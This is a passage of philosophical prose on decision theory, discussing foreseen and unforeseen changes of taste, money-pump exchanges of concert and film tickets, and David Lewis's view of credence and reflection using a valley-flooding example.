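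A foreseen change of taste is different. Suppose the woman choosing between a concert and a film knows that an illness will make noise unpleasant to her by next week. She now gives next week's concert a desirability of 2.8 and the film 2, even on the assumption that she will be ill, but by then the figures will be 1.2 and 1.8. If she holds a film ticket, she would pay a little today to exchange it for a concert ticket, then pay again next week to change it back, so she would have the same ticket she started with and have paid two fees.

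This looks like the loss in the dam example, but Lewis's diagnosis doesn't easily apply here. Her present tastes conflict with her later ones, as one person's may conflict with another's, but she never holds two opinions about how likely something is or values the same evening in two ways at once. She can avoid the fees by noticing that she will end up at the film anyway and declining the first exchange. The constraints on credence don't require her to start disliking noise now, unless she thinks she will learn from the illness how bad noise has been all along.

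If she does not foresee the change, she has no expected average for it to violate, and a bookmaker could exploit it only by knowing more about her than she does. She might walk through the valley and find, to her surprise, that she cares about untouched land. This would be a defect under Lewis's rule that a rational agent can always tell how an experience would affect her, but he meant the rule for an ideal subject who had made every conceptual discovery "in his cradle". He says real people would be unwise to imitate this subject. If someone has divided her credence among three hypotheses and "none of the above", and then thinks of a much better fourth hypothesis, she should move some credence to it.

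The constraints apply again as soon as she has expectations about what will happen next. If the walk has left her with credence 0.9 that flooding the valley would be wrong, and she expects to return to 0.5 once she has calmed down, she has to decide which state of mind to trust. If she trusts the calmer one, her credence should already be 0.5. If she expects only her taste for wild places to fade, her credence needs no such correction, though she has a good reason not to buy a cottage there this week.
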